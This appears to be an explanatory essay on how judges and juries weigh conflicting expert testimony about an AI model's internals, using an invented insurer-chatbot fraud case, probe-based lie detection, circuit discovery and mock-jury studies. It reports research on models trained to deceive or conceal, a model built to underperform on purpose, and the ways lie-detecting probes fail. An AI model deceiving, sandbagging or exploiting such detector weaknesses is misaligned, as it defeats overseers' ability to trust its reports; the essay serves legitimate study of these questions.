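# Juries, opposing experts and court-appointed neutrals in disputes over what happens inside an AI model

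## How a dispute about what an AI model knew comes before a judge or jury

In a lawsuit, people without technical training often decide technical facts. In an American civil trial, a jury decides the disputed facts, or the judge does if the parties go without a jury. Whoever decides is called the fact-finder. When the facts call for special knowledge, each side hires specialists to explain them, and the fact-finder chooses between those who disagree. Courts have long handled medicine, engineering and accounting this way. Disputes about AI can raise the unfamiliar question of what was happening inside a model when it produced a particular sentence. Researchers now have tools that bear on this question, but they disagree about what those tools can establish.

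Suppose a pipe bursts in a California home. The owner asks her insurer's chatbot whether her policy covers the damage, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that it does not. She pays $120,000 for the repairs herself and lets the claim deadline pass. When she learns that the policy did cover the damage, she sues the insurer for fraud. Her expert examines the language model behind the chatbot with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal numbers, and concludes that the model represented its answer as false while giving it. The insurer's expert examines the same model and says the probe picked up something else.

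The case is invented, but courts and tribunals have already held companies responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's wrong information, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany also refused to treat a medical practice's chatbot as a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Both rulings decided who is responsible for a false statement, and neither depended on what the model had internally represented as true.

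### Why the claim might depend on the model

The customer could bring claims that are easier to prove than fraud. One is negligent misrepresentation, which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1903. Negligent Misrepresentation* describes as covering false statements that the speaker honestly believed without reasonable grounds. A jury could find for her on that claim without deciding what the model "knew". But in California, fraud can bring punitive damages, which aren't available for an ordinary breach of contract.

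The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction on fraud, *CACI No. 1900. Intentional Misrepresentation* (2024), requires her to prove, among other things, that the insurer knew the statement was false when making it, or made it "recklessly and without regard for its truth", and that the insurer intended her to rely on it. Jurors decide whether the insurer knew or was reckless in question 2 of the council's verdict form, *CACI No. VF-1900. Intentional Misrepresentation* (2025), and a "no" ends the claim.

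In question 2, however, the defendant is the insurer, and the probe reads the model. Whether a company "knows" what a pattern inside its software encodes is a legal question that the technical evidence cannot answer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes a long scholarly debate about attributing knowledge to AI systems, and the alternative of ascribing intentions to them and judging them by objective standards. Fault in defamation also depends on knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* argues that algorithms cannot form the required intent, and predicts that courts will look at how the company designed, trained and deployed the model.

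The position in English law seems similar. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, suggested that a negligence inquiry should focus on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Freshfields notes that the Taskforce considers deceit, the nearest English equivalent of the customer's claim, harder to establish.

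So the customer needs a legal argument as well as a probe. She might argue that the chatbot spoke for the insurer as an employee would, and that the law should attribute its knowledge to the insurer as it would an employee's. Or she might offer the probe's finding as evidence that the insurer was reckless, because it deployed, without checking, a system that gave answers it internally represented as false. Both arguments are open to serious objection. If the judge rejects both, the experts' dispute becomes irrelevant to the case.

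If the judge accepts either, the wrong answer alone will not be enough. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates why with a program that tosses coins to write a sentence about whether a system will trade on insider information and whether it will report this truthfully. One time in four the sentence describes a concealed crime, but nothing in the program selects the false report for its effect on anyone. A chatbot's wrong answer about water damage may likewise be a mistake. Evidence about how the answer arose could distinguish a mistake from deception.

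Asking the chatbot whether it knew would be cheaper, but its answer may not count as evidence. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for treating a model's report about itself as evidence: the report must be about the machine producing it, and the state it describes must help to cause it. None of the systems she studied met both conditions. Those systems were small and their reports concerned consciousness, so the result is a reason for caution about commercial chatbots, not proof that they fail the same conditions.

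### What a probe reads

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. When a user types a question, the model combines the words with its weights in a long series of steps, called layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations. A juror could picture the activations as the readings on several thousand dials, all of which shift with every word. The weights and activations together are the model's internals, and researchers in the field of interpretability use them to try to explain the model's behaviour.

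A probe is a formula for turning those readings into one score. In the simplest kind, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a linear probe, the formula multiplies each reading by a fixed amount and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations at one layer, and the w's and b are numbers that the researcher fits to labelled examples. For a lie-detecting probe, a score above some threshold counts as "the model represented this as false". That phrase is shorthand for a statistical pattern, and using it doesn't require believing that the model has a mind.

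A probe depends heavily on how its training examples are labelled. In one case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the researchers asked each model whether each of about 450 statements was true, sometimes telling it to answer truthfully and sometimes telling it to deceive. They labelled a reply a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered wrongly on a statement it otherwise got right. This produced more than 5,000 transcripts per model. They trained the probe on 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest.

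In such a training set, the model was told to lie, so every lie is also an act of obedience. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would score just as well as one that had learned to detect falsehood. This problem is hard to avoid because, as *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out, many different formulas fit the same examples when there are fewer examples than adjustable parameters.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for exactly this confusion. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. On the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, all but one of the earlier probes they tried tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as the more truthful, and the exception failed a different test. The researchers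 then trained a probe of their own on examples that separated truth from obedience, and it sorted the answers perfectly.

Both experts in the insurer case can draw on this work. An insurer's chatbot operates under standing instructions, perhaps including one to be cautious about promising cover, and the insurer's expert can argue that the probe may have responded to that caution. The customer's expert can answer well if she built her probe to rule this out and can show the results. A good score on her own test questions would be a weak answer by itself.

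Barez and colleagues stress that even a probe that does track falsehood shows only that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that the model used the information to produce its answer, since later layers may not use it. Showing that the model represented the answer as false is therefore separate from showing that this representation contributed to the answer, which needs further experiments.

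Laboratory results may also not hold in other conditions. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The paper tested two probes, first on models instructed to lie and then on models that had learned through training to conceal something. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest replies, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the other, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The paper concludes that present detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Competent analysts using other interpretability tools can also reach different conclusions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found that 73.2% of pairs of defensible settings led to different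 conclusions.

### From complaint to verdict

The customer begins by filing a complaint, which she can do in federal court because she and the insurer come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The court will apply California fraud law and federal rules of procedure. If the complaint survives an early motion to dismiss, the parties enter discovery, in which each can demand relevant evidence from the other.

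Her expert cannot run a probe without access to the model's activations, and the insurer will probably resist providing it. The insurer may not even control the model if it rents it from a developer, which is not a party to the suit and has stronger protection against such demands. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how a party seeking access cannot justify the request without the information it is requesting. The paper examines 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples. Courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of them. If access is delayed, the developer may update or retire the model before anyone examines it.

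Each side then presents its party expert, a specialist it chooses and pays. The expert writes a report and answers the opposing lawyers' questions under oath. Access to experts is uneven because, as Cen and colleagues observe, AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise and outsiders find it costly to obtain.

Many cases end at this stage through settlement or summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. A Georgia court ended *Walters v. OpenAI* by summary judgment in May 2025, although the ChatGPT output at issue was indisputably false, as Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) recounts. On negligence, according to Benesch, the court drew on testimony from OpenAI's own expert that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

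If the insurer case continues, the judge must decide whether the jury may hear the experts, a role known as gatekeeping. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, the judge admits expert testimony only if it more likely than not rests on a reliable method, as Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* explains. Admission lets the jury consider the testimony, and the judge can admit two experts who contradict each other. For help with the technology, judges can consult Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter of the federal judiciary's manual on scientific evidence. The guide says judges need good questions more than coding skills, and one question it lists is whether the fact-finder understands an AI system's strengths, limitations and risks.

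At trial, each expert testifies and is cross-examined. The judge then instructs the jurors on the law, and they deliberate and complete the verdict form. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, and its verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. Jurors may believe all, some or none of an expert's testimony.

The usual standard of proof in a civil case is the preponderance of the evidence, which means the customer wins a disputed point if the jury thinks it more likely true than not. Some states require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud, and California requires it for punitive damages. The ordinary standard is much lower than scientific certainty, but a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the customer has met it, because accuracy is not the probability that the customer is right. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 65% of lies and 65% of honest mistakes,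 and one in ten of the chatbot's wrong answers is a lie. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the probe flags 65 lies and 315 honest mistakes, so a flagged answer is a lie only about 17% of the time. If half the wrong answers were lies, the figure would be 65%. The same probe result could therefore meet the standard or fall short of it, depending on what share of the wrong answers are lies, which neither expert may know.

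No known trial has depended on interpretability evidence. The disputes that Cen and colleagues examine concern access to code, data and records. Two suits against insurers are closest to the invented case. *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns a tool that predicts how much care patients need, and *Huskey v. State Farm* concerns software that routes claims and flags possible fraud. In both, the insurer argued that its employees or physicians made the real decisions. *Musk v. OpenAI* concerned the company's founding commitments, not what happens inside a model.

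### When the better witness has the weaker finding

The main risk in the insurer case is that the jury sides with the more persuasive expert when the other has the better-supported finding. This could hurt either side. The customer's expert might win by speaking clearly and citing an impressive accuracy figure from a probe she never tested for obedience. Or she might run every check and still lose to a confident opponent who quotes the published failures of other people's probes.

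A jury can wrongly side with the expert who has the weaker evidence only if the judge has admitted both experts. Persuasiveness must also be a poor guide to scientific support, because otherwise jurors could go by their impressions and still tend to be right. The jurors must be relying on credentials, fluency or confidence because they cannot weigh the experiments themselves, and cross-examination, the opposing expert and their own deliberation must all have failed to correct them. Finally, the finding must matter to the outcome. If internal emails show that managers knew the chatbot was misdescribing the policy and left it running, the jury may reach its verdict without relying on the probe.

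A judge who fears this result can appoint a neutral specialist. A court-appointed expert, under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, reports findings and answers questions from both sides. A technical advisor helps the judge understand the field but gives no evidence. A special master, under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53, carries out part of the court's work, such as supervising the experts' access to the model.

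## Why qualified experts disagree about the same model

Before appointing a neutral, a judge needs to know what the party experts disagree about. Some disagreements disappear once both experts have the same material, but others would divide two neutrals just as sharply. In the insurer case, the experts may have examined different things, analysed the same thing differently, or interpreted the same result differently. They may also disagree because of who hired them. These causes can combine, but a judge can separate them by asking about them in order, since debating what a result means has little point until both experts can reproduce it.

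| Cause of the disagreement | Question for both experts | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Different data or access | Did you examine the same version of the model, with the same instructions and the same conversations? | Giving both experts the same material |
| Different methods | Can you reproduce the other expert's numbers by running the other expert's analysis? | Having each expert run both analyses |
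| Different readings of one result | What else could have produced this result? | An experiment for which the two readings predict different outcomes |
| Partisanship | What did your client ask you to show, and how many specialists did it consult? | Evidence of how the client chose the expert and how the expert reached the opinion |

### Different data or access

Both experts may say they examined "the chatbot" when they tested different systems. A deployed chatbot is a language model plus the company's standing instructions and any policy documents the company supplies, and changing any of these changes the activations. Suppose the insurer refuses access to its system, so the customer's expert runs her probe on a public version of the model without the insurer's instructions and finds a strong sign of falsehood. The insurer's expert finds none in the deployed system, and both experts may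 be right about the systems they tested.

The choice of test lies also matters. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that basic detectors often fail on types of lie they weren't built on, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. Some newer probes do much better. They are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), four probes scored at least 0.98 on politically motivated falsehoods in every model but the smallest, although they had been trained on a different type of falsehood. On a model built to underperform at mathematics, the probes scored only 0.63. An expert could quote either figure accurately in a dispute over a chatbot that described an insurance policy, though neither was measured on that kind of case.

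The customer's side will usually have less to work with. Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers and deployers tend to have and their challengers tend to lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power, and the software infrastructure for running tests. Unequal access to any of these could lead the two experts in the insurer case to disagree. An expert might learn from the documentation that managers told the chatbot to avoid promising cover, and from the logs how often it wrongly denied cover to other customers. An expert who had the weights but too little computing power to run a large model thousands of times could not carry out some checks, and her opponent would criticise her for omitting them.

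Cen and colleagues point out that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. An insurer that will not hand over the weights could run the customer's tests on its own machines, or let a neutral run them. But supervised access brings its own disputes. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, the company let the plaintiffs search its training data on machines it controlled. After more than 150 hours of work, the plaintiffs lost their programs and search results from one of those machines, and the two sides blamed each other.

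Courts refused access to TrueAllele's source code in 21 of 24 cases, and the legal test for scientific evidence seems to have made little difference. State courts that asked whether scientists generally accepted the method refused in 12 of 13 cases, and state courts that applied *Daubert* refused in all three. The only federal court in the group ordered disclosure.

Two of these cases reached opposite results under similar tests. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court reasoned that the defence could learn enough from published descriptions and validation studies. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure, observing that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. The defence in *Pickett* could also point to a code audit of a similar program, FST, which had found that the program discarded some genetic data. This step was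 not in FST's documentation and could overstate the evidence of guilt.

These were criminal cases about source code, so the count doesn't predict the outcome of a civil dispute about a model's weights. But it does show how a judge may mistake unequal access for scientific disagreement, because the developer's expert cites studies and the outside expert can only say that they are incomplete.

### Different methods

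Even if the court ensures that both experts receive the same weights, instructions and conversations, they can get opposite results from two published probes.

von Klinski and colleagues had Llama 3.3 play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, and ran published probes on the answers. In the harder version of the test, they placed the true answer and the false one under the same character's instructions, so that a probe could not use the instructions as a clue. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.901. Another reached 0.328, which means that it usually rated the false answer as the more truthful. Yet the second probe had also scored 0.901 in an easier version, where the true answers came from an ordinary assistant. Both are linear probes, and they differ mainly in their training examples. The insurer's chatbot also plays a part, that of a claims assistant, so the choice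 between two such probes could decide what an expert finds.

Less visible choices, such as whether to fit a new probe for each prompt wording, can matter as much. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained probes on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals, under 14 differently worded instructions. Fitting a new probe for each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while using one probe throughout gave 0.875 to 1.000. On one wording, the two approaches scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes had classified every ally conversation in the validation set correctly, so two opposing experts could each truthfully testify that their probe had a perfect validation score.

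Besides probes, experts use circuit discovery to find the subset of a model's connections that produces a particular behaviour. Mahale's finding that 73.2% of pairs of defensible settings led to different conclusions came from this method. The two most common conclusions contradicted each other. Under 41.1% of the settings, the behaviour appeared to arise mainly in the model's early layers and in a large circuit, while under 28.5% it appeared to arise mainly in the late layers and in a small one. Requiring every analyst to use the same evaluation metric, the most influential single choice, would still leave 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers dominated, disagreement fell to 27.1% of pairs.

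That last number is more encouraging than the headline one. Circuits of equal size also agreed more often than random circuits did, so the method finds something real. The study covers one small, old model and one task, completing a sentence with the right name, and nobody knows whether the figures would be better or worse for larger models.

Publication doesn't settle such conflicts. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly correct but couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Peer review, one of the factors *Daubert* tells judges to consider, would have favoured both sides here.

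A judge can narrow the dispute by having each expert run the other's analysis. If the insurer's expert runs the probe that the customer's expert used and gets the same numbers, nobody has made a mistake in the computation, and the experts can turn to whether it was the right probe for a chatbot under instructions. If he can't reproduce her numbers, she has to explain why before anyone discusses what they mean.

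### Different readings of one result

The hardest disagreements begin when both experts accept the numbers. Jayabahu's game provides a clear case. In conversations with allies, the true number and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations might be measuring either. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite, which gives a simple relation:

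AUROC as a detector of the required answer = 1 − AUROC as a detector of truth

Jayabahu trained one model to deceive rivals, and it gave false answers in every rival conversation tested. The ally-trained probe scored 0.006 as a detector of truth. One expert could say that the model had learned to hide the truth, while another could say that the probe detected the required answer almost perfectly, at 0.994, and showed nothing about hiding. In a further experiment, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. This supported the second reading, because the true number could still be read from them.

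The game's instructions stated the secret number, so the successful probe may only have detected a copy of the input. Similarly, if the insurer's system feeds the policy to its chatbot, a probe might pick up the words "water damage is covered" from the text. That would show that the information was present, but not that the model represented its own answer as false.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. Explanations of neural networks are often not identifiable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, then checked every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, each with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations in terms of simple logical steps. As they widened the network's layers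 from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had only one circuit interpretation.

The problem may be milder in a commercial chatbot, because language models are much larger than the networks Méloux and colleagues tested and do far more varied work. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem is milder in larger models needs to demonstrate it. A court also needs much less than a complete explanation. Two experts could draw different circuits and still agree that the model represented its answer as false. Their disagreement matters only if the rival explanations lead to different answers to the question in the case.

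Experts can sometimes resolve a disagreement with another experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. One expert switches off B, sees no change, and concludes that A produces the output. Another switches off A, sees no change, and concludes that B does. Both experiments are sound. Someone can then give the system an input of 0 and force A to 1. The output becomes 1, which refutes the explanation that only B produces the output. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the A-only explanation.

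The chatbot's denial of cover might likewise have two causes, each sufficient on its own, a representation of the answer as false and a general tendency towards caution. If either were removed, the chatbot would still deny cover, and each expert could cite that result as proof that the other's cause was irrelevant. It would be more informative to activate each cause separately in conversations where the chatbot would otherwise confirm cover, to see whether it produces a denial. However, finding the right components to activate in a large model is still an open problem.

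*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that appeared to track the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. Probes can produce similar illusions. The paper reports that probes trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using a language model's activations beat guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on untrained copies of the model with random weights. On a grammatical task, probes at the middle layers did do significantly better than those on the random copies.

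The check is cheap enough for a judge to expect it. The expert makes B randomised copies of the model, repeats the whole analysis on each, and counts the number k that do at least as well as the real model:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If there are 20 copies and none matches the real model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the customer's probe fails this test, it is probably responding to the wording of the conversations. Passing rules out only that explanation, so the insurer's expert can still argue that the probe detects caution.

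Šekrst sets a standard for strong evidence about models' reports on themselves, and it extends naturally to the insurer case. The researcher must identify the internal state by something other than its tendency to produce the reports in question, then change that state while keeping the prompt fixed, and find that the report changes. In an example Šekrst gives of evidence that fails this standard, researchers subtracted a model's activations when it denied being conscious from its activations when it claimed to be, and used the difference to steer what it said. This showed only that the report depended on its own precursor. A probe built from instructed lies is open to the same objection.

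To meet the standard, the customer's expert would need to locate the representation of falsehood using material other than the chatbot's own false answers. She would then need to alter it during the original conversation, without changing the question, and see whether the chatbot still denied cover. This is difficult but possible. Šekrst cites Lindsey (2025), who inserted representations of known concepts into a model's activations and found that the model reported them about 20% of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false alarms.

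No experiment will resolve a disagreement about definitions. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the answer fits the character the model is playing. Another expert could instead judge the answer against the character's beliefs. If the insurer told its chatbot to act as a sceptical claims handler, experts using these two definitions could reach opposite conclusions from the same activations. The judge would then have to decide which definition the law of fraud requires, a question neither expert is qualified to answer.

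### Partisanship

Experts can also come to favour the side that pays them, a tendency known as adversarial allegiance. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk instruments. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, lawyers picking sympathetic experts cannot explain the difference.

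The gap was wider on the instrument that leaves more to the evaluator's judgement. Interpretability experts may also show a wide gap, because they choose the training examples, the layer and the threshold, and can defend many combinations. The experiment did not test interpretability researchers, though, and a shared protocol would leave them less discretion.

A judge cannot detect allegiance from the fact that each expert favours the side that called them, because parties don't call experts who hurt their case. Two honest experts would show the same pattern. Evidence of how an expert reached the opinion is more useful, and AI tools can now preserve some of it. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reports on a lawsuit over a 2020 explosion in Houston that killed three people. An expert hired by the manufacturer 3M used ChatGPT to write significant portions of his report. His prompts,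 which came out in the case, asked for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". He may already have reached that view on the evidence, and one case doesn't show how common the practice is. But the prompts gave the other side a record of what he had set out to show, which a finished report would not normally include.

Parties can also produce a lopsided contest without biasing anyone, by consulting several specialists and calling only the most favourable. Suppose every qualified specialist has a view, from 0 to 100, on how likely it is that the insurer's chatbot represented its answer as false. The views are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15. If a side consults n specialists and keeps the best for its case, the expected view of its witness is:

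40 ± 15 × e(n)

The sign is plus for the customer and minus for the insurer. The factor e(n) is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the mean and the most extreme of n draws. It is about 0.85 for three specialists, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty.

If each side consults ten specialists, the jury hears from experts at about 63 and 17. They are 46 points apart, while two specialists picked at random would differ by about 17 on average. Only about 6% of the field holds a view as favourable to the customer as her witness does. The midpoint is still 40, so a jury that chose it would reach the right figure.

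Now suppose the customer can afford to consult three specialists and the insurer thirty. The jury hears from experts at about 53 and 9, and the midpoint falls to 31. By consulting more specialists, the insurer has moved the apparent centre of the field by nine points, even though every witness testified honestly.

Assuming that experts form their views independently exaggerates the effect, because interpretability is a small field whose members share tools, teachers and employers. If shared influences accounted for half the variance in their views, the experts in the equal-budget case would stand on average at about 56 and 24. The effect of unequal budgets would shrink in the same proportion.

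A judge who knew how many specialists each side had consulted, and how widely the field's views varied, could infer the true average of 40 from 53 and 9. But Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 ordinarily lets a party withhold the opinions of specialists it consulted but does not plan to call as witnesses, so the judge will usually see only the two selected opinions.

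## How jurors decide between conflicting experts

The jurors in the insurer case would also see only the two selected opinions, and would have to choose one or set both aside. Researchers can seldom watch real jurors do this, so most of the evidence comes from mock-jury experiments, in which volunteers decide a simulated case while researchers vary one feature of it. If two groups hear the same evidence from witnesses with different credentials and reach different verdicts, the credentials probably explain the difference.

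Psychologists usually interpret the results with a theory of persuasion. It holds that people who are willing and able to follow an argument weigh its content (central processing), while others rely on cues such as the speaker's reputation (peripheral processing). Most jurors want to reach the right verdict, so the concern about technical evidence is that they will be unable to weigh it.

### Credentials, pay and difficult language

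Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a trial. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused his cancer. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist for the company. The researchers varied the biochemist's language, so that some jurors heard about "liver disease" and others about "hepatomegaly". They also varied his credentials, giving him either degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer publications. The company's expert always had strong credentials and spoke technically.

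| The worker's expert | Jurors who found for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Better credentials won the biochemist more votes when he spoke technically, but not when he spoke plainly. Modest credentials appeared to have an advantage when he spoke plainly, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The theory predicts this pattern, and the study is a standard citation for the claim that jurors rely on credentials when they can't follow the testimony.

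The evidence is weaker than that use suggests. The paper reports the difference between 91% and 64% as highly significant, with a p-value of 0.001. But those two groups had 12 and 16 members, so the percentages represent about 11 and 10 votes, and the same test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.18. The jurors' estimates of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer support the conclusion better, since 96% and 49% are far apart. The experiment shows that credentials can matter, but it doesn't give a reliable idea of how much. The jurors also heard no cross-examination and did not deliberate.

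The experiment also doesn't show that relying on credentials led anyone to a worse verdict, because the biochemist's evidence was the same in every version. But credentials could easily be a poor guide in a field as young as interpretability. For example, the customer's expert might be a recent graduate who has spent three years training probes, while the insurer's expert might be a celebrated professor of computer science who has never trained one.

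In *Hired Gun Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) ran three experiments that varied an expert's fee, credentials and frequency of testifying. Mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who charged high fees and testified often, and this effect was most likely to appear when the testimony was hard to follow. These cues could mislead jurors in a dispute about a model's internals. Few people have the skills to analyze them, so the same specialists may testify often and charge high fees, which jurors might wrongly see as signs of partisanship.

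### Noticing a flawed study

Without help, jurors seem to recognise some flaws in research and miss others. If they were better at recognising bad research, the expert's manner and reputation would matter less. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 people eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse case in which the defence expert described his own study of witnesses' memory. Some read about a sound study. Others read about a version that had no control group, had a confound (a second factor that changes along with the one under study), or allowed the experimenter's expectations to influence the results. Participants rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the other two flawed versions.

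This suggests that jurors may not see what is wrong with a probe when lying and obedience overlap in its training set, because that overlap is a confound. They may more readily see the problem if an expert never compared the model with randomised copies, which serve as a control group. Many will still need the point explained. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) cites a national survey in which only 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group.

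The legal system expects opposing experts to explain the science to jurors. The Supreme Court said in *Daubert* that cross-examination and contrary evidence would protect juries from weak science that a judge had admitted. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested this in a 2008 experiment, which Hans describes. Members of the public read about a criminal trial in which the defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some read no reply from the prosecution, and others read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the defence expert's methods.

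In Levett and Kovera's study, the opposing expert made jurors doubt the defence expert, whether his research was sound or flawed, and jurors returned more guilty verdicts. It made no difference whether the opposing expert criticised his methods. The researchers concluded that the opposing expert had made jurors more sceptical but no better at telling sound research from flawed.

Suppose 70% of jurors accept an expert's conclusion when the study is sound and 60% accept it when the study is flawed. An opposing expert who helps jurors recognize flaws might leave the 70% unchanged and reduce the 60% to 30%. One who only spreads distrust might reduce the figures to 50% and 40%. Jurors would then be no better at telling the studies apart, and the expert with the sound study would have lost 20 percentage points of support for no good reason.

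Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, attributes the scepticism to jurors inferring, when experts disagree, that the experts are hired guns and that scientists have reached no consensus. Both inferences will sometimes be correct, but jurors seem to draw them whatever the quality of the research. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, reached the same conclusion from three studies with other materials, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial.

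General distrust of experts also favours the insurer, because the customer has the burden of proof. If the jurors discount both experts, she has no evidence left about what the model represented and loses on that issue. The insurer's expert can therefore succeed by making the science look evenly disputed. In the experiment, the distrust hurt the defendant because the defence had called the original expert.

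*The effect of blinded experts on juror verdicts* reports a similar reluctance among 275 mock jurors who watched a staged malpractice trial with opposing medical experts. The researchers wrote the case so that the doctor had been negligent, but only 46% of the jurors who heard two ordinary party experts found negligence.

Hans contrasts Levett and Kovera's result with more recent work on forensic evidence. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett found in 2021 that a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge, or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who discussed methods and error rates was less effective. In a 2024 experiment on firearms evidence, however, a defence expert reduced the impact of the prosecution's testimony by describing research on the technique's limits.

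These studies show that opposing experts can be effective, but not that they help jurors find the truth, since a rebuttal that weakened sound and unsound evidence equally would also count as effective. The fingerprint result suggests that the insurer's expert may do better to examine the chatbot himself and report that he found no sign of falsehood than to tell the jury how often other people's probes have failed.

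### When mock jurors deliberate

The jurors in the studies so far decided alone, whereas real jurors talk first. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, came closer to a trial by sorting 192 students into 32 juries of six and playing them recorded testimony about PCBs and cancer. One expert relied on a published rat study that used a control group and gave the chemical in a realistic way. The other relied on an unpublished study that did neither. The two experts had similar credentials and fees. Each appeared for the worker in half the trials and for the company in the other half, so the researchers knew which verdict the better science supported.

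Thirteen of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the sounder study. About one in five failed to reach a verdict in the half hour allowed, which implies that roughly as many juries chose the wrong verdict as the right one. The jurors' individual answers look better, averaging about 16 before deliberation and 17 afterwards on a scale from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one). Those averages are hard to reconcile with so many unsuccessful juries, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

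The researchers also varied the cross-examination. Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts' credentials, fees and history of testifying. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. The jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after deliberating.

| Cross-examination of the weaker expert | Stronger expert, before and after | Weaker expert, before and after |
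|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and history only | 4.64, then 4.76 | 4.88, then 4.36 |
| The same, plus the flaws in his study | 4.52, then 5.07 | 4.45, then 3.52 |

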